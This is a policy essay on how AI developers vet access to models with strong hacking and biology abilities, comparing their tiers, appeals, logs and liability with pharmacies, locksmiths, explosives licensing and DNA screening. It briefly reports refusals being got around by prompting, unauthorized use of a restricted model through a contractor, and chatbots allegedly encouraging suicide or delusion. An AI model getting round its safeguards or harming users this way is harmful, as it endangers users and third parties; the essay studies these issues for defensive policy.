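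OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and that the model was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's later *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model that was better at finding and fixing flaws, so the highest level of access now gives users a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. Withholding the more capable model is probably a stronger safeguard than relying on refusals, because prompting may get around a refusal but cannot give users the more capable model's abilities.

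OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. This matters because a testing tool that reaches a neighbouring network can do damage even when its user is honest. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. An organisation with Red access needs separate approval.

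The newest general models are more restricted than older ones. OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol for Blue members, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red access. In May the company said safeguards would continue to block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems, even for trusted users. The models can still refuse requests from approved customers, including requests for legitimate work.

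### Biology, where the institution applies

OpenAI's biology programme takes applications from organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The research must also fit the institution's mission. A vaccine company that wants help with vaccine design should pass easily, while a furniture importer would have to justify the same request.

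OpenAI checks the institution's purpose, much like European chemical sellers do with business customers. But the sellers have to repeat their check at least once a year, while OpenAI approves a list of uses and then expects the institution to keep to it and report any material changes.

The approved uses can include clinical work, drug and vaccine development, public health, regulatory work and supervised teaching. A student could therefore benefit if her university joined, but a retired virologist who wants to keep up with her field has no obvious way to get access.

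The institution is also partly responsible for policing access. The terms cover channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate, and they call for a named person responsible for insider threats. If the institution suspects misuse or unauthorised access, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. These are good rules for catching dishonest employees like those in the pharmacy and Trenchant cases, but they depend on how seriously each institution takes them.

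OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and most customers must cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over a use that broke the terms. That gives a university's lawyers a reason to care about who uses the account. The programme covers OpenAI's general models, and organisations must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable biology model.

### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

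Anthropic began by restricting access to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It said this general-purpose model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

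The company decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the programme was expanding to about 150 more organisations. These included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The article also cited a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access.

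Until October, Anthropic ran a separate programme that reduced safeguards for vetted security teams on its less restricted models. It then merged the two programmes into the current Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main additional use | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as malware analysis | No figure given | No figure given |
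| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and exploit development | No figure given | No figure given |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, including confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
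| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals applying to Anthropic for Defense Access need a passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

The Red Team tier requires evidence of skill and standing. A testing company can show an accreditation, membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, has two testers with recognised certificates, and can provide a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

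Anthropic relies on something close to a professional credential, which other bodies have already issued, so it doesn't have to examine anyone's hacking skills itself. However, a dishonest tester can hold the same certificate as an honest one. The tester's organisation must also attest that it carries out background checks, and an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand.

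If an organisation exceeds its user limit for the Red Team or Specialized tier in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it removes enough people. This unusually strict penalty gives administrators a good reason to keep the list of users short. Everyone on the list must belong to the team named in the application.

Some activities are banned at every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also bans any request that states a malicious intent, but criminals can presumably avoid this rule by not stating theirs.

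Google, one of the Glasswing launch partners, had tried vetted access on a smaller scale. In April 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, free to selected organisations and professionals who applied to use it for research. It had also let academics apply for non-commercial use of the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Successful applicants received the weights, so Google could not monitor how they used them.

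### Refusals and appeals

NASTF reports how many locksmiths and technicians are on its registry, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's guidance for applicants gives the number of users approved or rejected. The best available figure is for Glasswing, which had roughly 200 organisations after its June expansion. Without rejection rates, outsiders can't tell whether the programmes reject many honest applicants or approve nearly everyone.

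According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company might refuse an organisation because its work falls outside the programme's defensive purpose, because the applicant's identity is difficult to confirm, or because someone could divert the access or compel the organisation to share it. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, who are the main buyers in the exploit trade.

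In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered an appeal form. The current guide says rejected applicants can reapply after seven days and recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence. That is much shorter than NASTF's one-year wait, but reapplying isn't the same as having someone else review the first decision. NASTF's committee has its faults, but it includes people who work in the trade.

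OpenAI is less forthcoming, and its support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, as with the DEA's red flags, but an honest applicant can't correct an error without knowing what it is.

OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue members after finding a technical problem in its own verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again under the current rules, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. Because OpenAI accepted that the fault was its own, a member who was investigating a break-in at the time might reasonably have expected better treatment.

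### Outsiders who used Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) added that one member's job at an Anthropic contractor had helped the group get in.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The group had reportedly used the model regularly for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared.

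Better vetting of Glasswing's members would not have prevented this, because the weakness was among Anthropic's own suppliers. A pharmacy employee who steals from stock poses the same problem. Anthropic had an advantage over Trenchant because the host of a model can revoke access, as Toh and Jain note in their three-tier proposal of October 2026. But revocation works only when someone notices the intruder, and in this case the first public account came from journalists.

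### Does a head start help defenders?

Both companies argue that defenders should get powerful tools before attackers do. *Asymmetry by Design* develops this into a policy called differential access. It describes three approaches for increasingly dangerous abilities: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. Even under the strictest approach, some defenders would get access first so that they can prepare for attackers having similar abilities.

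The argument's premise is that restriction is temporary. OpenAI said in February that many providers would soon offer models, including open-weight ones, with strong hacking skills, and Anthropic expected the abilities of Mythos Preview to spread soon. If they are right, vetting mainly gives defenders time, and its value depends on how much they repair before these abilities become widely available.

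Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 by October through its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of the flaws had been rated high or critical in severity. The company thinks the true impact is at least five times as large, because its data come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

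Far fewer flaws appear to have been fixed than reported. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent.

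This probably understates the programme's success. The ledger's total is close to the number of flaws Anthropic found in its own open-source scans, so it may include few of those partners found in their own products. A company like Microsoft can fix its own code without telling Anthropic. Maintainers may also have made repairs that were not yet in the ledger.

Even so, the figure is a problem for the defender-first argument. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and a model that finds flaws faster than they can repair them mostly adds to their backlog. Anyone who later gets a similar model can find the same flaws. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, which may do more good than giving more people access to the model.

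A more useful measure would be the share of serious flaws for which users had installed a fix before attackers could find the flaw. Nobody has published that figure for Glasswing.

### Who sets the rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic choose the criteria, judge the applicants and can change the terms. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A company may also have commercial reasons to approve a large customer or turn away a rival. There is no public evidence that either developer has made decisions for such reasons, but this would be hard to spot without published decisions.

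OpenAI says that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic relies on outside accreditations, and it reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government. It has suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. Such a body could also hear appeals. Until one exists, applicants have less protection than a quarry worker who fails a background check, because ATF must tell the worker how to appeal.

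Government involvement can make access harder for foreign users. A European grid operator that needs the Specialized tier depends on a review in which the American government takes part. Anthropic says that most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier, and that it is working with the government to admit more organisations internationally. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. A foreign researcher may therefore be excluded because of where she lives, however good her record is.

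### Small teams and independent researchers

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the open-source projects they rely on cannot afford them. Automated tools then search independent maintainers' code for flaws. O'Shei still welcomes the head start that vetted access gives, but doubts it will be enough once similar models are widely available.

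The criticism is fair for GPT-6 Cyber, which individuals can't apply for, but less fair for the lower tiers. Maintainers and freelance bug hunters can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, which includes its Mythos models. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. OpenAI offers Blue to individuals, and gives selected maintainers of important projects free credits and conditional access to a security tool.

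The remaining gap is that both companies generally reserve help with exploit development for organisations. Some of the best flaw-finders work alone, and a software company may not take their reports seriously without a working exploit. An individual with Defense Access can get help confirming that a flaw is real, which may be enough in many cases. If it isn't, she could join a firm, use a weaker model or, worst for defenders, sell the flaw to a broker.

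There are reasons to exclude individuals. An organisation has an address, an insurer and a reputation, and it can discipline an employee, whereas a person working alone may have only her account to lose. A respected non-profit could perhaps vouch for independent researchers and supervise their use, much as an employer does on the car key-code registry.

### Confidential work in the logs

A security tester's conversations with a model may describe an unfixed flaw in a hospital's network. If the developer keeps those conversations, its logs will collect the kind of information that a thief or foreign spy would want. The tester may also have promised her client that nobody else would see this information.

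Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. By default, people may review conversations that its automated systems flag. Organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme for internal work without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. This compromise is promising, but it wasn't generally available when the company last revised its guide.

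OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval. Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to keep must generally set up additional safety processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber through their own software.

Better storage doesn't solve the whole problem, because someone has to be able to read the records to detect misuse. A developer could reduce the exposure by deleting unflagged conversations quickly and letting only a few reviewers see the rest. Clients who can't accept even that may have to keep their testers on ordinary tools, which would be a loss if the model finds flaws that people miss.

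### When general release stops

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause did not cover models already on sale.

The decision could make vetting much more important. At present, a rejected applicant can still use a recent model with its ordinary safeguards. If Anthropic keeps giving new models to selected customers during the pause, rejected applicants will have no access to those models, even for work unrelated to hacking. Accountants and novelists would have to wait because someone else might misuse the same model, and they could not qualify for earlier access as security professionals.

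## Which credentials, checks and records carry over to AI

The trades described so far check people in broadly similar ways, but they ask for very different evidence of why someone wants access.

| Field | What the gate covers | Who vets | Proof of purpose | What the log holds | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car key codes, US | Data for one car | NASTF | Owner's documents, matched to the car | Every job | NASTF suspends or expels the member |
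| Opioids, US | A drug | State boards and the DEA | A prescription, which the pharmacist also assesses | Every supply to a patient | The professional loses a licence or registration |
| Pseudoephedrine, US | A precursor | The shop, from an identity document | None in most states | Every sale, usually in a shared log | Sales stop at the limit until enough time passes |
| Explosives, US | A material | ATF | None | Sales and stock | ATF revokes the licence or refuses to renew it |
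| Explosives precursors, EU | Chemicals | A national authority, or the seller for business customers | The buyer's account of why she needs it | Every sale | The licence expires or the authority withdraws it |
| Zero-day exploits | Working code | Buyers and sellers themselves | A promise about the final customer | Private contracts, at most | The software's maker fixes the flaw |
| AI access programmes | Fewer refusals or a more capable model | The developer | A description of planned work, sometimes with outside evidence | Most requests | The developer withdraws access |

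Only the key-code registry and the pharmacy require evidence for each job or patient. ATF and the AI programmes mostly approve customers in advance.

### What a credential proves

Existing licences mostly certify competence or a clean record. A locksmith who passes a skills exam knows how locks work, and a quarry worker cleared by ATF has no disqualifying conviction. Neither is strong evidence of the holder's intentions. Peter Williams, who stole exploits from Trenchant, would probably have passed every check that AI developers now apply.

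Credentials are still worth asking for, because someone with a licence or a job has something to lose. They should work reasonably well in biology, where most people who need detailed help with dangerous pathogens belong to an institution that has a safety officer and a reputation to protect.

Credentials are harder to use for security research, because few countries license it and many good researchers taught themselves. Singapore is an exception. Since 2022 it has required licences for businesses and freelancers who sell penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). But the licence covers only selling the service, so a hobbyist who finds a flaw in her own router doesn't need one. An AI developer that accepted only licensed testers would turn her away.

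AI developers can rely on a credential only if the issuer confirms that it belongs to the applicant and tells them if it is later revoked. A scanned certificate isn't enough, because it doesn't prove who holds the credential or show whether it is still valid. An employer's login system meets both conditions fairly well, since employees who leave the company lose their login and the AI access with it. Independent researchers need another way to qualify, such as a public record of flaws they have reported responsibly.

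### Should AI users need a licence?

Some proposals would require a licence, much like a driving licence, to use any advanced AI system. In a light version, users would take a short online course, pass a test and prove who they are. Companies that served unlicensed users would face penalties.

A driving test makes sense because most harm on the roads comes from carelessness or lack of skill. A course for AI users could likewise teach people not to paste a client's medical records into a chatbot. It would do little about deliberate misuse, because someone planning fraud can pass a test on why fraud is wrong. The useful part of an AI licence would be the verified name, which a developer can ask for without the course.

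Much of the economic evidence on occupational licensing is discouraging. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of 11 studies, but with better quality in only two of 12. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared American states in a 2023 paper and estimated that licensing an occupation raised wages by about 15 per cent and cut employment by about 29 per cent.

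Licensing can work when incompetence is dangerous and customers can't easily detect it. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied American midwifery laws between 1900 and 1940 and found that licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 per cent.

These studies concern people who sell services, so the percentages don't carry over to people who use software, but the burden of meeting entry requirements does. Even a five-hour course would take five million hours from every million users, most of whom want help with letters and spreadsheets. It would also exclude people without official proof of identity, whom the World Bank has estimated at about 850 million.

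A related proposal would license the engineers who build AI products. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, discussed a law journal article proposing that they set technical standards and police themselves, as doctors do. He saw the appeal but doubted it was feasible. Licensing engineers would not help a developer decide whether to trust a particular customer.

A general licence for AI users therefore doesn't seem worthwhile. A narrow one is easier to defend if it covers only the most dangerous AI abilities, costs little and offers more than one way to qualify. Anyone who didn't want those abilities wouldn't need a licence.

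### Finding an equivalent of the car

A locksmith can compare the owner's documents with the car in front of her, but a model receives text, and anyone can type a convincing reason. So checking an AI user's purpose requires some fact from outside the conversation that the developer can confirm.

When a customer wants to test the security of a live computer system, an AI developer could require proof of control over the system before its model attacks anything. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already require such proof. They ask the applicant to place a particular code on the site or in its address records, which someone without control of the site normally can't do. The developer could use the same check and restrict its model to the addresses that pass. If a hospital hired an outside tester, the hospital's own staff would have to place the code, which would also confirm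 that the hospital had agreed to the test.

Such a check would have helped considerably to show whether the user in OpenAI's published comparison had permission to attack a live system, but control isn't quite the same as permission. A junior employee may be able to edit a website without the authority to order an attack on it. Some equipment, such as a factory controller, has no public address to check. In such cases, the developer could ask for a signed authorisation that names the systems and dates, and telephone the client in a sample of cases.

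Looking for flaws in software needs a different check, because a researcher can often study a copy on her own computer without anyone's permission. One option is to adapt NASTF's form, which a locksmith files within five days of the job. A researcher who gets help with an exploit could be required to show, within a set period, that she had reported the flaw to the software's maker. This check would come too late to stop the first misuse, but it would make it harder to keep collecting exploits for sale.

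American universities that receive federal money for genetic engineering generally have a biosafety committee that reviews planned experiments. Its approval covers particular people, organisms and procedures, so an AI developer could compare a user's request with it. Under Britain's 2024 guidance, suppliers of synthetic DNA should similarly verify identity on every order and ask repeat customers to update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. For some regulated organisms, customers must also prove that they are legally authorised to obtain the sequence.

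Biosafety committees mainly review laboratory work, so a scientist who only models proteins on a computer may have no approval to show. The AI developer would have to rely on her institution to vouch for her.

Most questions come with nothing the developer can check. A novelist may want to know how a poison works, and a parent may want to know which cleaning products are dangerous together. Asking them for a reason would mostly reward people who lie well. The developer should consider how much harm anyone could do with the answer, answer at the level of a good textbook, and keep the few most dangerous details for users with credentials.

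### A shared log for rival developers

An AI operator can record far more than a pharmacy can, including every action the model takes, but each developer sees only its own customers.

Suppose a developer bans a security tester for using its model to attack a hospital without permission. She can apply to a rival the next day with the same passport and certificate, and the rival will find nothing against her. Doctor shopping worked the same way before states set up prescription databases.

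AI companies share some information. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the members signed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats, and capabilities of concern. The Forum's *Progress Update* announced plans to try sharing with AI companies outside the group.

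In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet also announced that they would share information about Chinese-linked attempts to steal their technology (FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026)). Fierce competitors can therefore cooperate when someone threatens their own property. They have less to gain from a record of customers who misused a model, because it would mainly protect other people. Neither arrangement, as publicly described, includes such a record.

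The law is another obstacle. An agreement among several rivals not to serve someone may look like an illegal boycott. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes an exemption from competition law, modelled on one Congress created in 2015 for companies sharing information about cyberattacks. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls for a formal sharing centre that includes government agencies, and argues that the existing industry scheme lacks the legal protection needed for sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that uncertainty about what companies may share can undermine their efforts.

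Legal protection might not be enough. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) reports that sharing data and tools remains difficult even in child protection, where hotlines, police and technology companies all want the same result. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), researchers interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers about customers who fake evidence to claim refunds. Ten thought privacy rules obstructed shared fraud databases. One also said it was difficult to link several accounts to the same person, even where customers had to register under their real names.

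How much privacy users lose depends mostly on what the companies share. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, so a common database of conversations would do serious harm if it leaked, and the police would very much want access to it. But the developer who receives the tester's new application needs to know only that a rival removed her, when, and roughly why.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggests copying the schemes financial companies use to share signs of fraud without handing over proprietary data. Britain has a long-running one called Cifas, whose members must have evidence strong enough to take to the police before they record someone as a suspected fraudster. An entry can last six years, and some people have discovered theirs only when their bank closed their account. A mistaken entry on an AI list could shut a security tester out of every leading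 model, which might end her career.

A sensible shared list would cover only members of the vetted programmes, whose identities the developers have already checked. An independent body could hold the list and answer queries about one applicant at a time. The developer that added someone to the list would have to notify that person and correct any mistakes, and a developer that received a match would have to investigate before refusing the applicant. Everyone else could still use AI without being listed. This would leave out plenty of misuse, but access is most dangerous and records are most reliable in the vetted programmes.

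### Revocation, audits and appeals

Revocation is the easiest mechanism to copy. NASTF can only stop a locksmith from getting more codes, and the DEA has to go through a legal process to close a pharmacy's supply. The host of a model can switch off an account within seconds. It can also withdraw access in steps, which the older trades mostly can't do. A tester under suspicion could lose help with exploits but keep the ordinary model during an investigation, so a false alarm would harm her much less than a suspension harms a locksmith.

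Audits also take little work if the developer checks only a sample. A testing firm that runs 200 jobs a year would have to produce four signed authorisations if the developer checked one job in 50. NASTF gives members seven days to respond to an audit, which seems reasonable here too. The firm wouldn't know which jobs the developer would choose, so it would have to keep proper paperwork for all of them. Auditors would need to be able to tell a genuine authorisation from a forged one, probably by contacting the client.

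Appeals take more staff time, because a person has to read each case. But the vetted programmes are small compared with the AI services overall, and developers already handle appeals on a larger scale. Anthropic publishes figures for banned accounts and processed appeals, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). It could publish similar figures for applications to its Cyber Verification Program.

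NASTF's deadlines and mixed committee are worth copying, but not its rule that a member who appeals gives up any further legal remedy. Whoever reviews an appeal should have had no part in the first decision. A developer can also usually tell an applicant that it couldn't confirm an employer or a past job and still not reveal how it detects fraud.

### Checking DNA orders

American law on drugs and explosives puts its strictest controls on materials and leaves most of the knowledge open. If the same approach worked for biology, an AI developer wouldn't be solely responsible for deciding who may learn what.

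Synthetic DNA is the most promising area in which to try applying existing credentials, checks and records to AI. A laboratory sends a supplier a genetic sequence as text, and the supplier makes the physical molecule. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls this a critical control point between designing something on a computer and making it.

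One review of the evidence suggests that AI has so far helped more with computer work than with laboratory work. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, novices with access to models from mid-2025 were not significantly better at completing laboratory tasks, though they made modest progress on some steps. In another study, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate on computer-based biological tasks as those without it. Today's models are considerably stronger than those in the laboratory trial, and some researchers already think people overestimate how hard the hands-on work is. These are reasons to secure the DNA supply before the skills barrier gets any lower.

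A check on DNA orders also applies whichever model the customer used. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The number of tools is small. Still, a hosted model's operator can't stop a design made with someone else's open model, but a DNA supplier may be able to.

Suppliers began screening orders voluntarily in the late 2000s, after a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 from a company that did not vet the order adequately. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes how major suppliers agreed on common rules through an industry consortium, while smaller ones remained inconsistent. According to RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union*, this is because the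 supplier pays for screening but everyone benefits from it.

The United States tightened its rules on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative sets out the details in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

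The policy extends to benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. A new machine must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised. NASTF wants something similar for key-programming tools, but it has to persuade toolmakers to join, whereas the government can withhold research funding. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

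The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded work. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many suppliers may screen all their customers anyway, but a company that sells only to private buyers has little reason to.

Experts quoted in the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) broadly welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen, and that the rules don't cover synthesisers already in laboratories. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in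 a natural pandemic too.

Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. The Senate version would require suppliers to verify every customer, according to ARI (2026), an AI policy group. It would also require them to look for suspicious patterns across orders while protecting privacy. If suppliers can do that without showing each other their customers' research, AI developers could learn from the method.

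Other countries are behind. Britain's guidance is voluntary, and New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. Euronews (2026) reported that no European law governed these purchases as of June 2026. The European Commission has proposed a law that would require suppliers to check that customers have a legitimate need and to report suspicious transactions. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

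RAND estimated that compulsory screening across the EU would bring €4.6 billion a year in benefits, or about €6 for every €1 spent, compared with €193 million a year from voluntary measures (Peresson and Stadler, 2026, in *Closing the implementation gap*). These figures are rough because nobody can know how often screening would prevent a disaster. The large gap between them is more informative, because under a voluntary scheme a determined buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't take part.

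Screening must also keep up with AI. Older software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that it may not recognise an unfamiliar harmful design. NIST's testing will be much less useful if it covers only past threats. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a target for 90 per cent of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests in 2030. They also want DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. They write for Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this area.

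None of this would justify removing the biology safeguards from AI models while screening coverage is so patchy. But as screening improves, developers could answer more of the ordinary questions that their filters now block. They could also share some of the vetting with DNA suppliers. A laboratory that has already proved its identity and purpose to a supplier could choose to pass that proof to an AI developer instead of filling in much the same form again.

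### Hacking needs no material

A hacker needs a computer and an internet connection, which nobody can sensibly ration. Someone with a working exploit can use it without going through a supplier. Supplier checks, which help control drugs and explosives, therefore give AI developers much less help with hacking, and restricting the model matters more than it does in biology.

In AI, the closest equivalent to a restricted material is the model's ability to act. A hosted model that explains an attack provides information, but one that carries out the attack must connect to the target, and the operator can block that connection. Developers could therefore let models explain known flaws fairly freely, but allow live attacks only against systems whose owners have confirmed the test. Users could still copy code the model writes and run it elsewhere, so help with writing new exploits needs its own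 restrictions.

Defenders against hacking can repair the flaws a model finds, but nobody can quickly make people immune to a new virus.

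## Liability: who answers when access is misused

When access controls fail and someone is harmed, the victim bears the loss unless the law shifts it to someone else. Older professions place responsibility on the person who misused the access, on whoever granted it, or on an insurer. As of December 2026, AI law mainly holds the person who misused the access responsible. Courts are still working out when developers should pay for harm their users cause, and the United States has no general law requiring developers to know who their users are.

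### The user, the gatekeeper and the insurer

If users expect to be caught, criminal penalties give them a reason not to misuse their access. Peter Williams received more than seven years in prison for selling Trenchant's exploits. But prison is a weak deterrent for someone using a false name in another country, and it doesn't deter someone who plans to die. Matthew Livelsberger and Guy Bartkus both died before police identified them. A prison sentence also doesn't compensate victims.

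Penalties on gatekeepers give them a reason to check customers and keep records, but also to refuse honest people, as some pain patients have found at the pharmacy. A large company can treat a settlement as a business expense, while a pharmacist who loses her licence can no longer practise. AI developers don't need a licence to operate in the United States, so regulators can't penalise them by revoking one.

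An insurer has a reason to investigate a customer before selling her a policy and to charge more if she looks risky. This is part of the appeal of requiring insurance for access, as the car key-code registry does. However, liability insurance normally excludes harm the policyholder intended, and California law forbids insurers from covering it. A locksmith's policy may pay for a car door she damages by accident, but not for a car she steals. Bonds against employee dishonesty fill part of this gap by covering an employer whose staff steal.

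AI developers could require vetted security firms to carry both kinds of cover. Many of these firms already have professional insurance because their clients insist on it. But AI risks are hard to price, because insurers set prices from past claims and there have been few AI claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Some specialists see an opportunity in covering AI risks. Armilla, for example, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform badly.

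### Terms of use and the chatbot lawsuits

AI companies' terms of use ban harmful activity and limit what a user can claim from the company. OpenAI's consumer terms cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous year. Such a cap can't bind a stranger the user harms, because the stranger never agreed to it.

Most of the prominent lawsuits over chatbot answers concern users who harmed themselves. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

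In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that he had broken its terms by using the service without a parent's consent and getting around its safeguards. If courts accept that argument, terms of use could give developers considerable protection from liability. The argument seems weak where the company could have foreseen that teenagers would ignore the terms.

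Two other cases are closer to misuse of access because the victim was someone other than the user. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him.

The other case followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content but had not told the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. The attacker then opened a second account. The family of a girl wounded in the shooting sued OpenAI in March.

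That case raises the question of what a gatekeeper owes other people after it revokes someone's access. Since the 1976 *Tarasoff* ruling, California's psychotherapists have had a duty to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. A similar duty for AI developers might save lives, but a broad one would lead them to report many novelists and angry teenagers to the police.

### California, New York and the European Union

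California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Neither law gives the victim of an attack a right to sue.

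Another California law, AB 316, matters more to victims because it stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove her case.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act doesn't require an identity check on every user, but its accompanying voluntary code of practice lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure.

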